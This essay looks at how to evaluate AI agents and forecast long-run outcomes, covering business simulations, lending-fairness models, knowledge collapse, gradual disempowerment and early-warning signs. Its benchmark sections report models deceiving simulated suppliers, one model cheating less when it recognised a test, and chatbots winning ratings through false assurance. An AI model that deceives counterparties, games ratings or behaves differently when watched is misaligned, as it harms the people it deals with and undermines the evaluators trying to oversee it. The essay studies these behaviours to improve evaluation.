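A business simulation has an obvious outcome measure, the money left at the end. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) had agents run a fictional software company for 500 simulated days. An agent starts with $1 million and no customers, and the simulation ends early if its cash falls below zero. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with large customers. It can search the company's databases, but it can't see how satisfied customers are or how much they would pay. Costs arrive immediately, while the benefits of research and a good reputation may take weeks to appear.

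Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. The table shows five of them and a simple set of fixed rules that used no AI model.

| Who ran the company | Final cash in the best run | Bankrupt runs | Average days survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | $15.8 million | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 | 462 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 | 294 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 | 378 |
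| Qwen 3.7 Max | $0.37 million | 0 of 3 | 500 |
| GPT-5.5 | $0.03 million | 2 of 3 | 401 |

Ranking models by their best run favors those that take big risks. GPT-5.6 Sol ranks second among the models even though two of its three companies went bankrupt around day 190. Qwen 3.7 Max lost most of its money but never went bankrupt, so an owner who needed the company to survive might reasonably prefer it. All three runs used the same random seed, the number that determines the simulator's chance events, so the results can't show whether the ranking would hold in a different market.

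The fixed rules beat every model, but Chen and colleagues found them by trying many settings in the simulator, while each model had to learn the market as it went along. The rules and the models all fell far short of the estimated maximum of $2.2 billion.

Final cash can also be a poor measure of the company's condition. In its best run, Claude Opus 4.8 had lost all its customers by about halfway through, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none left by day 420. Of these three models, only Claude Fable 5 still had customers in the final week. Winding a company down may be sensible when the agent knows that the score depends on cash on day 500, but a real owner usually wants the company to continue after that. An evaluator who cares about the company's condition at the end should therefore conceal the final day, or score the value of the remaining business as well as the cash.

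Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a smaller business. An agent gets $500 and a vending machine, finds suppliers by email and tries to make as much money as it can in a year. In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* reported averages over six runs of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, $10,537 for Grok 4.7 and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5.

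The bank balance doesn't measure how the agents treated other people. All three newly tested models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Two models could finish the year with the same balance even if one had cheated its suppliers throughout. In a real business, the cheated suppliers might stop delivering or sue after that year ended.

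The two simulated businesses don't give the same picture of the models. These four appear in both:

| Model | Vending-Bench 2, average | CEO-Bench, best run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $70,620 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | $11,313,982 |
| GLM-5.2 | $8,314 | $54,327 |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | $33,260 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol have similar results in the vending machine simulation, but GPT-5.6 Sol's best software company made 160 times as much. Averages and best runs aren't strictly comparable, and running a software company requires different skills. Still, running a business for a year evidently takes more than one ability, and neither simulation can measure it alone.

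An agent's results also depend on its harness, the program that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. Chen and colleagues used a minimal harness that cleared the agent's history every simulated week and kept only a notes file. When they ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, two popular harnesses for programming, both models took fewer turns per simulated day and made less money than in the minimal harness. A company should test an agent in the harness it intends to use, since results from another harness may not carry over.

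### How long a test has to be

A one-week test can miss behavior that appears later, even though Akkil and colleagues consider the towns' overall outcomes essentially fixed within the first week. In the Claude town, a seven-day test would have found no crime and no sign of lying. According to the paper's daily counts, the model used to detect deception flagged no actions there in the first nine days, two on the tenth, and 29 in total by the end.

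An early lead in a business can also disappear. In one CEO-Bench run, GPT-5.5 reached $6.58 million but finished with about $33,000. Its peak was well above Claude Opus 4.8's final result.

Chen and colleagues also ran a 50-day version, in which no model finished with more than its starting cash. They take this as evidence that models have trouble coordinating decisions even over a short period. But the agents knew they had only 50 days, so they may have behaved differently than they would in the first 50 days of a long run, when heavy spending can be a good investment. To find out whether early results predict late ones, an evaluator would have to compare day 50 with day 500 in the same runs.

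Some other early measures look promising. In the first month, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 predicted how much cash they would have four weeks later much more accurately than three models that soon went bankrupt. Collinear AI's *YC-Bench*, a one-year simulation of a start-up, found that using a notes file was the strongest predictor of success across 12 models. In both cases the researchers already knew which models had done well, so the measures still need to be tested on new models. The same applies to statistical warning signs of an approaching collapse.

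An evaluator can run a few worlds to the end and find, for each measure, the day after which the models' ranking stops changing. Later tests could stop soon after the latest of these days. In the Claude town, that day would fall well into the second week because of deception. The evaluator should still run some tests to the end, because a new model may go wrong later than the old ones did.

### When the agents recognise the simulation

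Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth on Vending-Bench 2 in November. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12*, from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026), reports that the model recognised the test and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. When a supplier went bankrupt, the model suspected a trap. It bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. Its suspicion may have made it cautious, but a model that was already cautious might also have ordered little.

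A small experiment gives more direct evidence that such recognition changes behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task with an incentive to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt identified the task as part of a benchmark. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, since it comes from one task and a couple of days' work.

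If Fable 5.2 behaves similarly in simulated towns and businesses, results there could understate how often it would cheat in real use. Evaluators can at least measure this effect by running the same world with and without such a line. cheema (2026) makes a similar request of Anthropic in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic's audits found that awareness of being tested influenced a choice by the related Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of transcripts, but they gave little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

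### Evidence that a simulation predicts real deployment

One way to check a simulation is to see whether it reproduces known facts about the world. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an artificial society with tens of thousands of agents. Its market prices sometimes moved by extreme amounts, and large moves clustered together, as they do in real markets. Better-educated agents also tended to be richer, with a correlation of 0.65, but this match with the real world is weaker evidence because the society's rules reserved some occupations for agents with enough education. A simulation could reproduce all these patterns and still be wrong about which of two models will lie to a customer.

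The simulated suppliers and customers that agents deal with are a particular weakness of these tests. Chen and colleagues point out that suppliers in Vending-Bench are language models, which can reward promises that no real supplier would believe. A model could then earn a high score by persuading other models. In CEO-Bench, customers decide by explicit formulas that compare price with quality. This prevents an agent from winning them over with false promises, but it also means the test can't show how real customers would react to being misled.

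Better evidence would come from running the same models in a simulation and in real work, with the predictions written down first. Each model would then give one pair of results, just as each drug trial gives one pair of early and late effects. In December, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* provided some of the real-world results. Three models each started five real businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help. The models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

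All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra finished first, losing an average of $89 and making no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 sales and lost an average of $203, and Gemini 4 Neon made one sale and lost $256. An agent that did nothing would have beaten all three. As in the simulated towns, the model with the best score had failed at part of the job. The 77-hour run was too short to show whether Fable's customers would eventually have made its businesses profitable.

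Three models are also too few to validate a simulation. There are only six ways to rank them, so a simulation that ranked them at random would match the real order one time in six. With five models, the chance is one in 120. The real test also has to last long enough to reach the outcome that the simulation predicts, so three days of sales are not enough to check a prediction about a year of trading.

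An evaluator can get more observations by predicting the effect of a change, because this requires only one model. Suppose a simulation predicts that teams of agents will report more problems if one agent in each team is responsible for safety. A company with 200 such teams could randomly choose half of them, make one agent in each responsible for safety, and count how many known problems each of the 200 teams reports over the next three months. If the simulation correctly predicts the size of the effect for this change and a few others, the company would have good reason to trust its prediction for the next one.

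Until someone has done this, bad behaviour in a simulation is more informative than good behaviour. An agent that invents prices for simulated suppliers has shown that it will do so in at least some circumstances, and its developer can search the logs of real negotiations for the same behaviour. An agent that never lied in a simulation may have been honest, but it may also have recognised the test, or the simulation may have ended before it would have lied.

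## Simulating how a deployed system and its surroundings change each other

A simulated town of agents leaves out most of what an AI system changes in real use. For example, a bank's lending software affects applicants' credit records, which then affect whom the software approves the next year. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of response to a new system: people change their habits, organisations change their rules, and other companies retrain their algorithms. A model of both the system and its surroundings can show where these responses will lead if its assumptions are close enough to the truth, but a benchmark score can't, because the benchmark doesn't change in response to the system.

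Building one takes six steps:

1. Choose the state variables, the quantities that carry over from one period to the next, such as each applicant's credit score.
2. Write an equation for how each of them changes in one period.
3. Add the system's decision rule, such as "approve everyone above a certain score".
4. Estimate the parameters from records or experiments.
5. Run the model forward, starting each period from the end of the last.
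6. Change the assumptions one at a time and see whether the conclusion survives.

The choice of state variables limits what the model can reveal. If it tracks only credit scores, it can't show applicants leaving for another bank.

### Equal approval rates that lower credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled one round of lending. They assumed that repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If the chance of repayment is ρ, the expected change is 75ρ − 150(1 − ρ) points, which is positive only if ρ is above two-thirds. In one version, the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so lending is profitable only if ρ is above 80%. A bank that maximises profit will therefore refuse some people whose scores would rise on average with a loan, but it won't lend to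 people whose scores would fall on average.

That can change if the bank has to approve the same share of each group, a fairness rule known as demographic parity. Suppose 900 people from a larger group and 100 from a smaller one apply. In the larger group, 60% have a 90% chance of repaying and the rest have a 30% chance. In the smaller group, 20% have a 90% chance, 20% have a 70% chance and 60% have a 30% chance. Without the rule, the bank approves 60% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one. With the rule, it makes the most money by approving 60% of both, because turning away good borrowers in the larger group would cost more than the extra defaults in the smaller one.

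| Share of smaller group approved | Repayment chance of the last people added | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (maximum profit) | 90% | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +12.0 |
| 60% (equal approval rates) | 30% | −4.5 |

At release, the equal-approval rule passes the fairness test perfectly and the profit-maximising rule fails it. After one round of loans, the equal-approval rule has lowered the smaller group's average score, while the profit-maximising rule has raised it.

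Liu and colleagues found the same effect in a simulation based on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. Equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black applicants when a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, but not when a default cost ten times that profit, which makes the bank more cautious about everyone. Another common rule, which equalises approval rates only among people who would repay, caused no decline in either case. But Liu and colleagues prove that either rule can raise, lower or leave unchanged a group's average score.

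The repayment rates in this simulation came from real records, but the 75 and 150 points were assumptions. In the invented example, 38% of the smaller group repay a loan under equal approval and 22% default. If a default lowers a borrower's score by c points, the group's average score changes by 28.5 − 0.22c under equal approval and by 13.5 − 0.02c under profit maximisation. Equal approval is therefore better for the group if c is below 75. If c is between 75 and about 130, equal approval still raises the average score, but by less than profit maximisation does, and if c is higher, it lowers the average. An evaluator needs to know which of these ranges c falls in to say which rule is better.

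To estimate c, a bank needs records of how borrowers' scores changed after their loans. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) presents a method that learns from such outcomes, so the bank doesn't need to know the equation in advance. Estimating ρ is harder because the bank doesn't see whether the people it rejected would have repaid. It could learn this for applicants just below its cutoff by approving a small random share of them. If the bank has been underestimating the smaller group, it has also been lending that group too little, and Liu and colleagues show that a rule requiring more loans is then more likely to help.

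With a good enough model of outcomes, the bank could skip the fairness rule and choose the approval rate that raises the group's scores most while keeping lost profit under a set limit.

### When applicants leave or adapt

Everyone in that model keeps applying, but in *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues let applicants leave. Each simulated applicant can see the bank's decisions about ten others, eight of them from the same group. Rejected applicants who could have repaid leave if this is their second rejection in a row or if they see their own group rejected more often than the other. Those whom the bank correctly rejects as likely to default also leave.

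The table compares four ways of training the bank's software. The counterfactual rule requires an applicant to have the same chance of approval at a later date as they would if they belonged to the other group. Unfairness measures how far the two groups' outcomes have diverged over time, where zero is perfectly fair.

| Rule | Applicants left at step 5 | Gap in retention between groups at step 2 | Unfairness at step 5 |
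|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 15.0% | 26.6 points | 0.244 |
| Equal approval rates | 18.0% | 9.4 points | 0.610 |
| Equal approval among those who would repay | 22.4% | 4.2 points | 0.329 |
| Counterfactual rule | 24.2% | 0.8 points | 0.053 |

With no fairness rule, the disadvantaged group left much faster, and the bank's results looked fairer than in a version where nobody could leave. The same survivorship bias distorts long experiments on online platforms.

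The counterfactual rule succeeds partly because its training target is closely related to the measure of unfairness. The simulation also improves one group's finances five times as fast as the other's at every step, with or without loans. Dankloff and colleagues call the results preliminary and have not yet tested other sizes and mixtures of social network.

Other simulations train the lender to anticipate later effects. In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems* (2023), a long-term rule kept unfairness very low and still made a profit, though less than a rule that ignored fairness. Rules that enforced fairness at every step lost money. *Simulating Eutopia* describes a lending simulator where borrowers change their behaviour in response to the lender. Software trained with those responses produced better long-term efficiency and equity, though only within the simulator.

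Feedback can also create two stable end states. *Wealth Dynamics Over Generations* (2022) models university admissions in which a population can settle at either a low or a high level of wealth. Admitting more applicants either removes the low end state or raises the wealth level of both. Two admission rules could look alike in their first year and still lead to different end states if only one admits enough applicants to remove the low one.

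### A policy that looks worse at first

*Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics* (Wu, Abebe and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of distributing limited help. One always helps the people who are worst off, an idea the paper associates with the philosopher John Rawls. The other helps whoever would benefit most right now. In the paper's model, well-off people gain more from help, and badly off people lose more without it.

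Suppose there is enough help for two of ten people at each step. Help adds 12 units of welfare to a well-off person and 10 to a badly off one. Without help, a well-off person loses 1 unit and a badly off one loses 2. If five people start well-off and five start badly off, helping two well-off people raises average welfare by 1.1 units in the first step, compared with 0.9 for helping two badly off people.

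The policies' ranking later reverses. Helping the worst off eventually makes everyone well off, and average welfare then grows by (2 × 12 − 8 × 1)/10 = 1.6 units per step. The other policy keeps helping the same two people while the remaining eight decline, so growth falls to (2 × 12 − 8 × 2)/10 = 0.8. An evaluator who compared the policies after one step would reject the one under which average welfare eventually grows twice as fast.

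This result requires enough help to keep everyone from sinking. If everyone has the same limits, the share of people helped times the smallest gain from help must exceed the share not helped times the largest loss. Here the first product is 0.2 × 10 = 2.0 and the second is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the condition is met. Wu and colleagues prove that the ranking reverses when the budget is too small for any policy to stop people from sinking.

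The assumption about losses matters just as much. If everyone loses the same amount without help, the two policies do equally well in the long run, and if well-off people lose more, helping those with the most to gain does better. Choosing people at random eventually does as well as helping the worst off, but takes longer, so the advantage of helping the worst off comes mainly from not abandoning anyone.

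Wu and colleagues also ran the model with starting incomes from a US household survey, and the policies' ranking reversed after a few hundred steps. They didn't use the survey to estimate the gains and losses, and a step has no fixed length in real time, so a government can't use the simulation to predict how many years the reversal would take.

### How AI advice could erode shared knowledge

The knowledge-collapse model by Acemoglu and colleagues, mentioned earlier, applies the same method to AI advice. A doctor who works through a difficult case benefits mostly from understanding this patient, while the small addition to general knowledge of diseases benefits everyone. The main variables are:

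- **X**, the stock of general knowledge, measured as the precision of the community's best estimate of how the world works (one divided by the variance of its error);
- **e**, the effort each person puts into learning;
- **τ**, the precision of the AI's advice about a person's own situation;
- **I**, the number of people who pool what they learn.

The law of motion is

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λ·I·e(t)) + Σ²

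where λ is how much a unit of effort adds to general knowledge, and Σ² is how fast the world changes and makes old knowledge obsolete. For example, let Σ² be 0.1. If people add 1.67 units each period, the stock stays at 3.33. If they stop, it falls to 2.5, then 2.0, then 1.67.

People choose how much effort to make by weighing its burden against what it adds to their own success. Good AI advice makes effort less worthwhile, but general knowledge makes it more worthwhile, because details about a patient are useless to someone who doesn't understand the disease. If the return on effort falls by 1%, effort falls by about ε%, where ε is the elasticity.

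Collapse can sustain itself only if ε is above 4. When X is small, the loss from a changing world is roughly Σ²X², so halving X cuts the effort needed to maintain it to a quarter. The effort people choose shrinks in proportion to X^(ε/2). If ε = 2, halving X cuts this effort to a half, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. If ε = 6, the effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, so knowledge keeps shrinking.

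| Elasticity of effort | Precision of AI advice | General knowledge in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any | One positive level, lower when the AI is more precise |
| Above 4 | Below a critical value | A high level if the starting stock is above a tipping point, otherwise zero |
| Above 4 | Above the critical value | Zero from any starting point |

More precise advice also raises the tipping point, so a community that was safe with a less precise AI may not be safe with a more precise one. For very large communities, the precision that maximises welfare is 1/(1 + 1/ε) of the critical value, which is at least 80% when ε is above 4. Nobody has measured the critical value, and this leaves little room for error in estimating it.

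### Which assumptions drive the collapse

The result depends on the assumptions that knowledge of one's own situation is worthless without general knowledge, and that people get no personal reward for adding to the general stock. Kallel and El Louadi (2026) point out in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* that licensing, liability and reputation keep doctors and engineers learning even when a machine answers well. Such people may have a low elasticity, while people who only want an answer may have a high one. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has identical cohorts with no overlapping generations, and argues that including overlapping generations would change its stability results.

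Kallel and El Louadi's most important objection is that AI can produce general knowledge itself. AlphaFold, for example, has added a vast number of protein structures to what biologists know. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this with an extension of their model in which AI adds a fixed amount of general knowledge each period, so knowledge never reaches zero, but more precise advice still lowers it. Kallel and El Louadi instead let AI's contribution grow as AI improves. If it grows fast enough to replace the lost human effort, better AI raises the stock of knowledge. Whether it grows that fast is therefore the point in dispute, and the answer may differ between mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, and fields where checking takes years.

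AI may also help people pool what they know, but Acemoglu and colleagues find that this doesn't prevent the decline unless pooling improves quickly enough as advice gets better. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, a related paper by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, models AI that pools people's beliefs. When the AI updates too quickly, no way of training it reliably improves learning across a wide range of conditions. Specialised local systems do better, and replacing them with one global system makes learning worse on at least one subject.

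Some evidence suggests that people have become less willing to share what they work out. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study in which questions on the programming site Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, relative to comparable sites. But programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis, and people who save time on routine questions may spend it on harder ones.

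To measure how people react, Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams that get AI assistants at different times and counting public contributions such as shared documentation. This would be useful, but the result couldn't be compared directly with the threshold of 4, because their elasticity measures how effort responds to the AI's accuracy, whereas the threshold applies to how effort responds to its own return. A study lasting a few months would also miss changes in professional norms.

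They also propose checking whether AI advice gets worse in fields that use it heavily. That would test their own version of the model, in which the AI draws on the shared stock of knowledge. In the original model, the AI stays equally precise and its advice loses value because people can no longer use it, so steady AI accuracy would not refute that model. A better test of the original would be whether people given equally accurate advice make worse decisions as general knowledge declines.

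### Simulated users and simulated hindsight

Developers can also simulate individual users and use the results in training. A person who rates a chatbot's advice right away has to guess how well it will work out, and the chatbot can raise its rating by making that guess too optimistic. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues had a language model simulate what would happen next and showed the outcome to the rater before the rating. They tested this on advice about shopping, restaurants and online courses. Models trained this way served users' real goals better than models trained on immediate ratings, including in evaluations with people.

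In an invented example, a shopper asks whether a television has a certain feature, and the assistant doesn't know. Saying "yes" gets an immediate rating of 9 out of 10, while admitting uncertainty gets 6. After the purchase, the shopper who heard "yes" gives a 9 if the feature is there and a 1 if it isn't. The shopper who heard the honest answer checks before buying and gives a 7. If half of televisions have the feature, "yes" averages 5 in hindsight, compared with 7 for the honest answer, so training on hindsight ratings favours the honest answer.

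But suppose the simulator is wrongly set up as if 90% of televisions have the feature. "Yes" then averages 8.2 in simulated hindsight, and training favours the false assurance again. This happens whenever the simulated share is above 75%. If the same model gives the advice and simulates the outcome, it will probably make the same mistake both times, and running more simulations won't reveal it. Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes can help even when they rely on the model's own assumptions about the world, since they at least separate the rating from the persuasive reply. Developers can reduce the remaining risk by taking facts such as product features from real records.

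Longer periods are harder to simulate. A simulator can look up whether a television has a feature, but to simulate a student after a year of AI tutoring, it needs a correct account of how students learn. If it counts every clear explanation as learning, it will reward a tutor that does all the student's work.

### The argument that human influence could erode gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this kind of reasoning to whole societies. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs human authors and audiences. This dependence gives people leverage even where they have few formal rights. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, competition pushes each institution to rely less on people, and strikes, spending and votes lose some of their influence. Changes in one institution then spread to others, for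 example when companies that need few workers lobby for laws that suit them. People could permanently lose influence even if every AI system follows its instructions.

A small calculation shows why early data might not reveal this. Suppose AI systems make 1% of important decisions in two countries. In one, the ratio of AI decisions to human decisions grows by 50% a year, because each institution that delegates puts pressure on others to do the same. In the other, it grows by 5%. After a year, the AI shares are 1.5% and 1.05%. After twenty years, they are 97% and 3%.

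This example assumes that growth rates never change, which critics can reasonably doubt. People may notice a loss of influence and pass laws to stop it. They may also keep their influence without working, as pensioners and shareholders do today. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies that these protections could weaken too, because the courts and governments that enforce them are subject to the same pressures.

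Another objection is that loyal AI advisers could warn people and help them organise, but a hypothetical example from Trivedi and colleagues gives reason to doubt that loyalty to individuals is enough. In the example, competing AI systems make false restaurant bookings to secure tables for their own users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and the evening ends with empty tables in fully booked restaurants and hundreds of people unable to dine. Each system did its job, so making each one more loyal would not have helped, though an agreement between them might have.

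The argument's most serious weakness for forecasting is that it includes no measured rates. It identifies a possible end state, but forecasters can't use it to estimate whether reaching that state would take ten years or two hundred, or how strongly people would resist. Governments could start by tracking quantities such as the share of tax revenue that comes from people's work and how often officials overrule an AI recommendation.

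### Checking a simulation against cases it was not built from

An easy first check on a simulation is to switch the feedback off. If applicants can't leave and scores can't change, a lending model should give the same approval rates every year, and any drift means the code has an error.

A harder check is whether the model can reproduce a past case that wasn't used to build it. A bank could fit its model to loans made before it changed its cutoff, then predict borrowers' scores after the change. If the model predicts no better than a simple forecast, such as the old trend continuing, its extra equations haven't improved the prediction.

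Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold chatbots offers a good test of simulated users, because the warm versions' early lead in engagement shrank while signs of attachment grew. A developer could give simulated users only the first day's ratings and see whether they reproduce both changes. The language model simulating the users must not have been trained on the published results, so an unpublished trial would be better.

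Modellers should also build a rival model with a different mechanism and fit it to the same records. A model in which AI adds to general knowledge and one in which it doesn't might fit today's data equally well yet predict opposite long-run outcomes. Running either model a thousand times won't settle which is right, but comparing their predictions can show which quantity to measure next.

The past case must include the kind of change the forecast is about. Ten years of records from a bank that never changed its lending rule can't show whether a model correctly predicts the effects of a new rule. Similarly, data from a community well above a tipping point are little help in locating that point.

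## Forecasting the endstate from early data

A simulation needs equations for how a system and its surroundings change, and a surrogate index needs past records that include the long-run outcome. Forecasters who have neither can still extend a trend, watch for signs of an approaching threshold, estimate the probability of rare events from a small sample, or ask people for their judgement.

| Method | Data it needs | Common reason for failure |
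|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend | The same measure on many dates | The process behind the trend changes |
| Watching for warning signs | Long, frequent, evenly spaced measurements | The change comes suddenly, or healthy systems show the same signs |
| Estimating rare events | Hundreds of typical requests, with a chance of failure for each | Users start making different requests |
| Asking forecasters | Precise questions and a record of past forecasts | Forecasters share a wrong assumption |

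### Extending a trend

1. Collect the same measure on many dates, using a test that doesn't change.
2. Choose a scale on which the points lie roughly on a straight line. For something that grows by a constant percentage, that is a logarithmic scale.
3. Fit the line without the latest points and check how well it predicts them.
4. Extend it about as far ahead as that check covered.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one capability score. Seven models that set records from March to December 2025 scored between 144.6 and 155.1, and the best-fit line through their scores rises by 12.4 points a year. Extended into 2026, the line gives 155.9 for 5 February and 156.8 for 5 March. The models that set records on those dates scored 156.2 and 158.6, so the line was too low by 0.3 points after two months and by 1.7 after three.

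A forecaster may know a trend's growth rate much better than its level. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, tracks the length of task that models can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in those human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way. That factor equals 1.2 doublings, so if the length doubles every four months, the forecast date for reaching a given length could be wrong by about five months either way.

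### A trend that broke in 2026

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before developers train it further to reason and follow instructions. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Extending the old trend by nine months would have given a forecast fall of 0.017, while the new trend gives 0.117.

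The size of the break is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts it at a factor of four to ten, depending on how one fits the lines. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the code sample is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

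Forecasters also disagree about the cause of the fast decline, which matters more for the future than the exact slope. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the decline should slow when the backlog runs out. If the cause is AI speeding up research, the decline could continue or get faster. The existing data points fit both accounts, so a forecaster should write down what each implies for the next few models.

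An industry-wide trend can also hide differences between companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that progress in Epoch AI's score became roughly twice as fast in 2024 because OpenAI's models sped up, while Anthropic's showed a similar change only in late 2025. Someone who looked only at the industry's best model could mistake Anthropic's later speed-up for a second general acceleration.

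A forecaster can test for a break in a trend by comparing how well a single line and a line with a bend predict points left out of the fit. In Epoch AI's analysis of four capability measures, progress on three accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived. A single line best fitted the fourth measure, which comes from a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. A break in one measure therefore doesn't establish a break in another. Techkoll reports that two broad capability indices show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss.

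Two systems can also have equal loss early on and still end far apart. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, later training that rewards a model for good results. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on this later training.

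In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress a forecast of loss would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as capability at the open-weight frontier, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%, so even a perfect forecast of loss would have missed about half of their progress.

### Two starts on either side of a threshold

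Extending a trend works especially badly near a threshold. In an invented example, x(t) is the share of a company's staff who check an AI's work. People tend to check if most of their colleagues do and to stop if most don't:

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.1·x(t)·(1 − x(t))·(x(t) − 0.5)

A share of exactly 0.5 stays constant. Above 0.5, the last bracket is positive and the share rises, and below 0.5, the share falls. The table follows two companies that start two percentage points apart.

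| Step | Start at 0.49 | Start at 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.490 | 0.510 |
| 10 | 0.487 | 0.513 |
| 50 | 0.466 | 0.534 |
| 100 | 0.385 | 0.615 |
| 200 | 0.027 | 0.973 |

One company ends with nobody checking and the other with everybody checking. After ten steps, the gap between them has grown only from 0.020 to 0.026. Extending a straight line through those two gaps gives about 0.13 at step 200, but the true gap is 0.95.

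More precise measurements of x would help only if the forecaster also knew the threshold. A forecaster who estimated it at 0.48 would expect everybody at both companies to end up checking.

### Why systems recover slowly near some thresholds

Researchers have looked for signs that a system is approaching a threshold without having to model the system. One proposed sign is that it recovers more slowly from small shocks, which is called critical slowing down. Similarly, a marble nudged in a steep bowl returns quickly to the bottom, but it takes longer as the bowl flattens.

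Recovery also slows in the example if the threshold rises. Suppose everyone checks the AI's work and a busy week causes a few people to stop. With the threshold at 0.5, the shortfall shrinks by about 5% per step and halves in 14 steps. If growing workloads push the threshold up to 0.9, the shortfall shrinks by only 1% per step and takes 69 steps to halve. Nearly everyone still checks the AI's work, so this change is hard to see in the average.

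Real systems receive new shocks all the time. A simple description is the first-order autoregressive process

x(t+1) = φ·x(t) + ε(t)

where x is now the distance from the usual level, ε is a new random shock and φ is the correlation between successive values. The variance of x is 1/(1 − φ²) times that of the shocks. When φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, this multiple rises from 1.33 to 5.26, because old shocks are still present when new ones arrive. An approaching threshold should therefore raise both the correlation and the variance.

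To look for these signs, a forecaster would:

1. Measure the system at short, equal intervals.
2. Remove seasonal patterns and the long-term trend.
3. Calculate the variance and the correlation between successive values in a window that moves through the record.
4. Set an alarm level using past cases, including systems that stayed healthy.
5. Count false alarms and misses on new cases.

The method needs a lot of data. With n measurements, the standard error of the correlation φ is roughly √((1 − φ²)/n). If φ is 0.5 in the first 26 weeks of a year and 0.9 in the next 26, the change estimated from weekly measurements would have a standard error of about 0.19, so even a rise as large as 0.4 would be barely distinguishable from chance.

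### False alarms in beehives and lakes

*Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) tested these signs on ten beehives in northern Italy. Five hives had a mite infestation and eventually collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Sensors recorded the temperature inside the hives every 20 minutes.

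The table shows how often each sign would correctly identify the collapsing hive in a random pair where one hive collapses and the other survives. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Sign | Daily averages | Readings every 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Rising variance | 32% | 53% |
| Rising correlation between successive values | 48% | 38% |
| Falling average temperature | 57% | 66% |

The simplest warning sign did best, but it was still a poor alarm. Proverbio and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that best separated the hives that collapsed from those that survived. With daily averages, the alarm went off for three of the five collapsing hives and all five survivors. With more frequent readings, it went off for all ten hives. Ten hives are too few to estimate success rates precisely, and choosing the threshold on the same hives should have made the results look better than they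 would on new ones.

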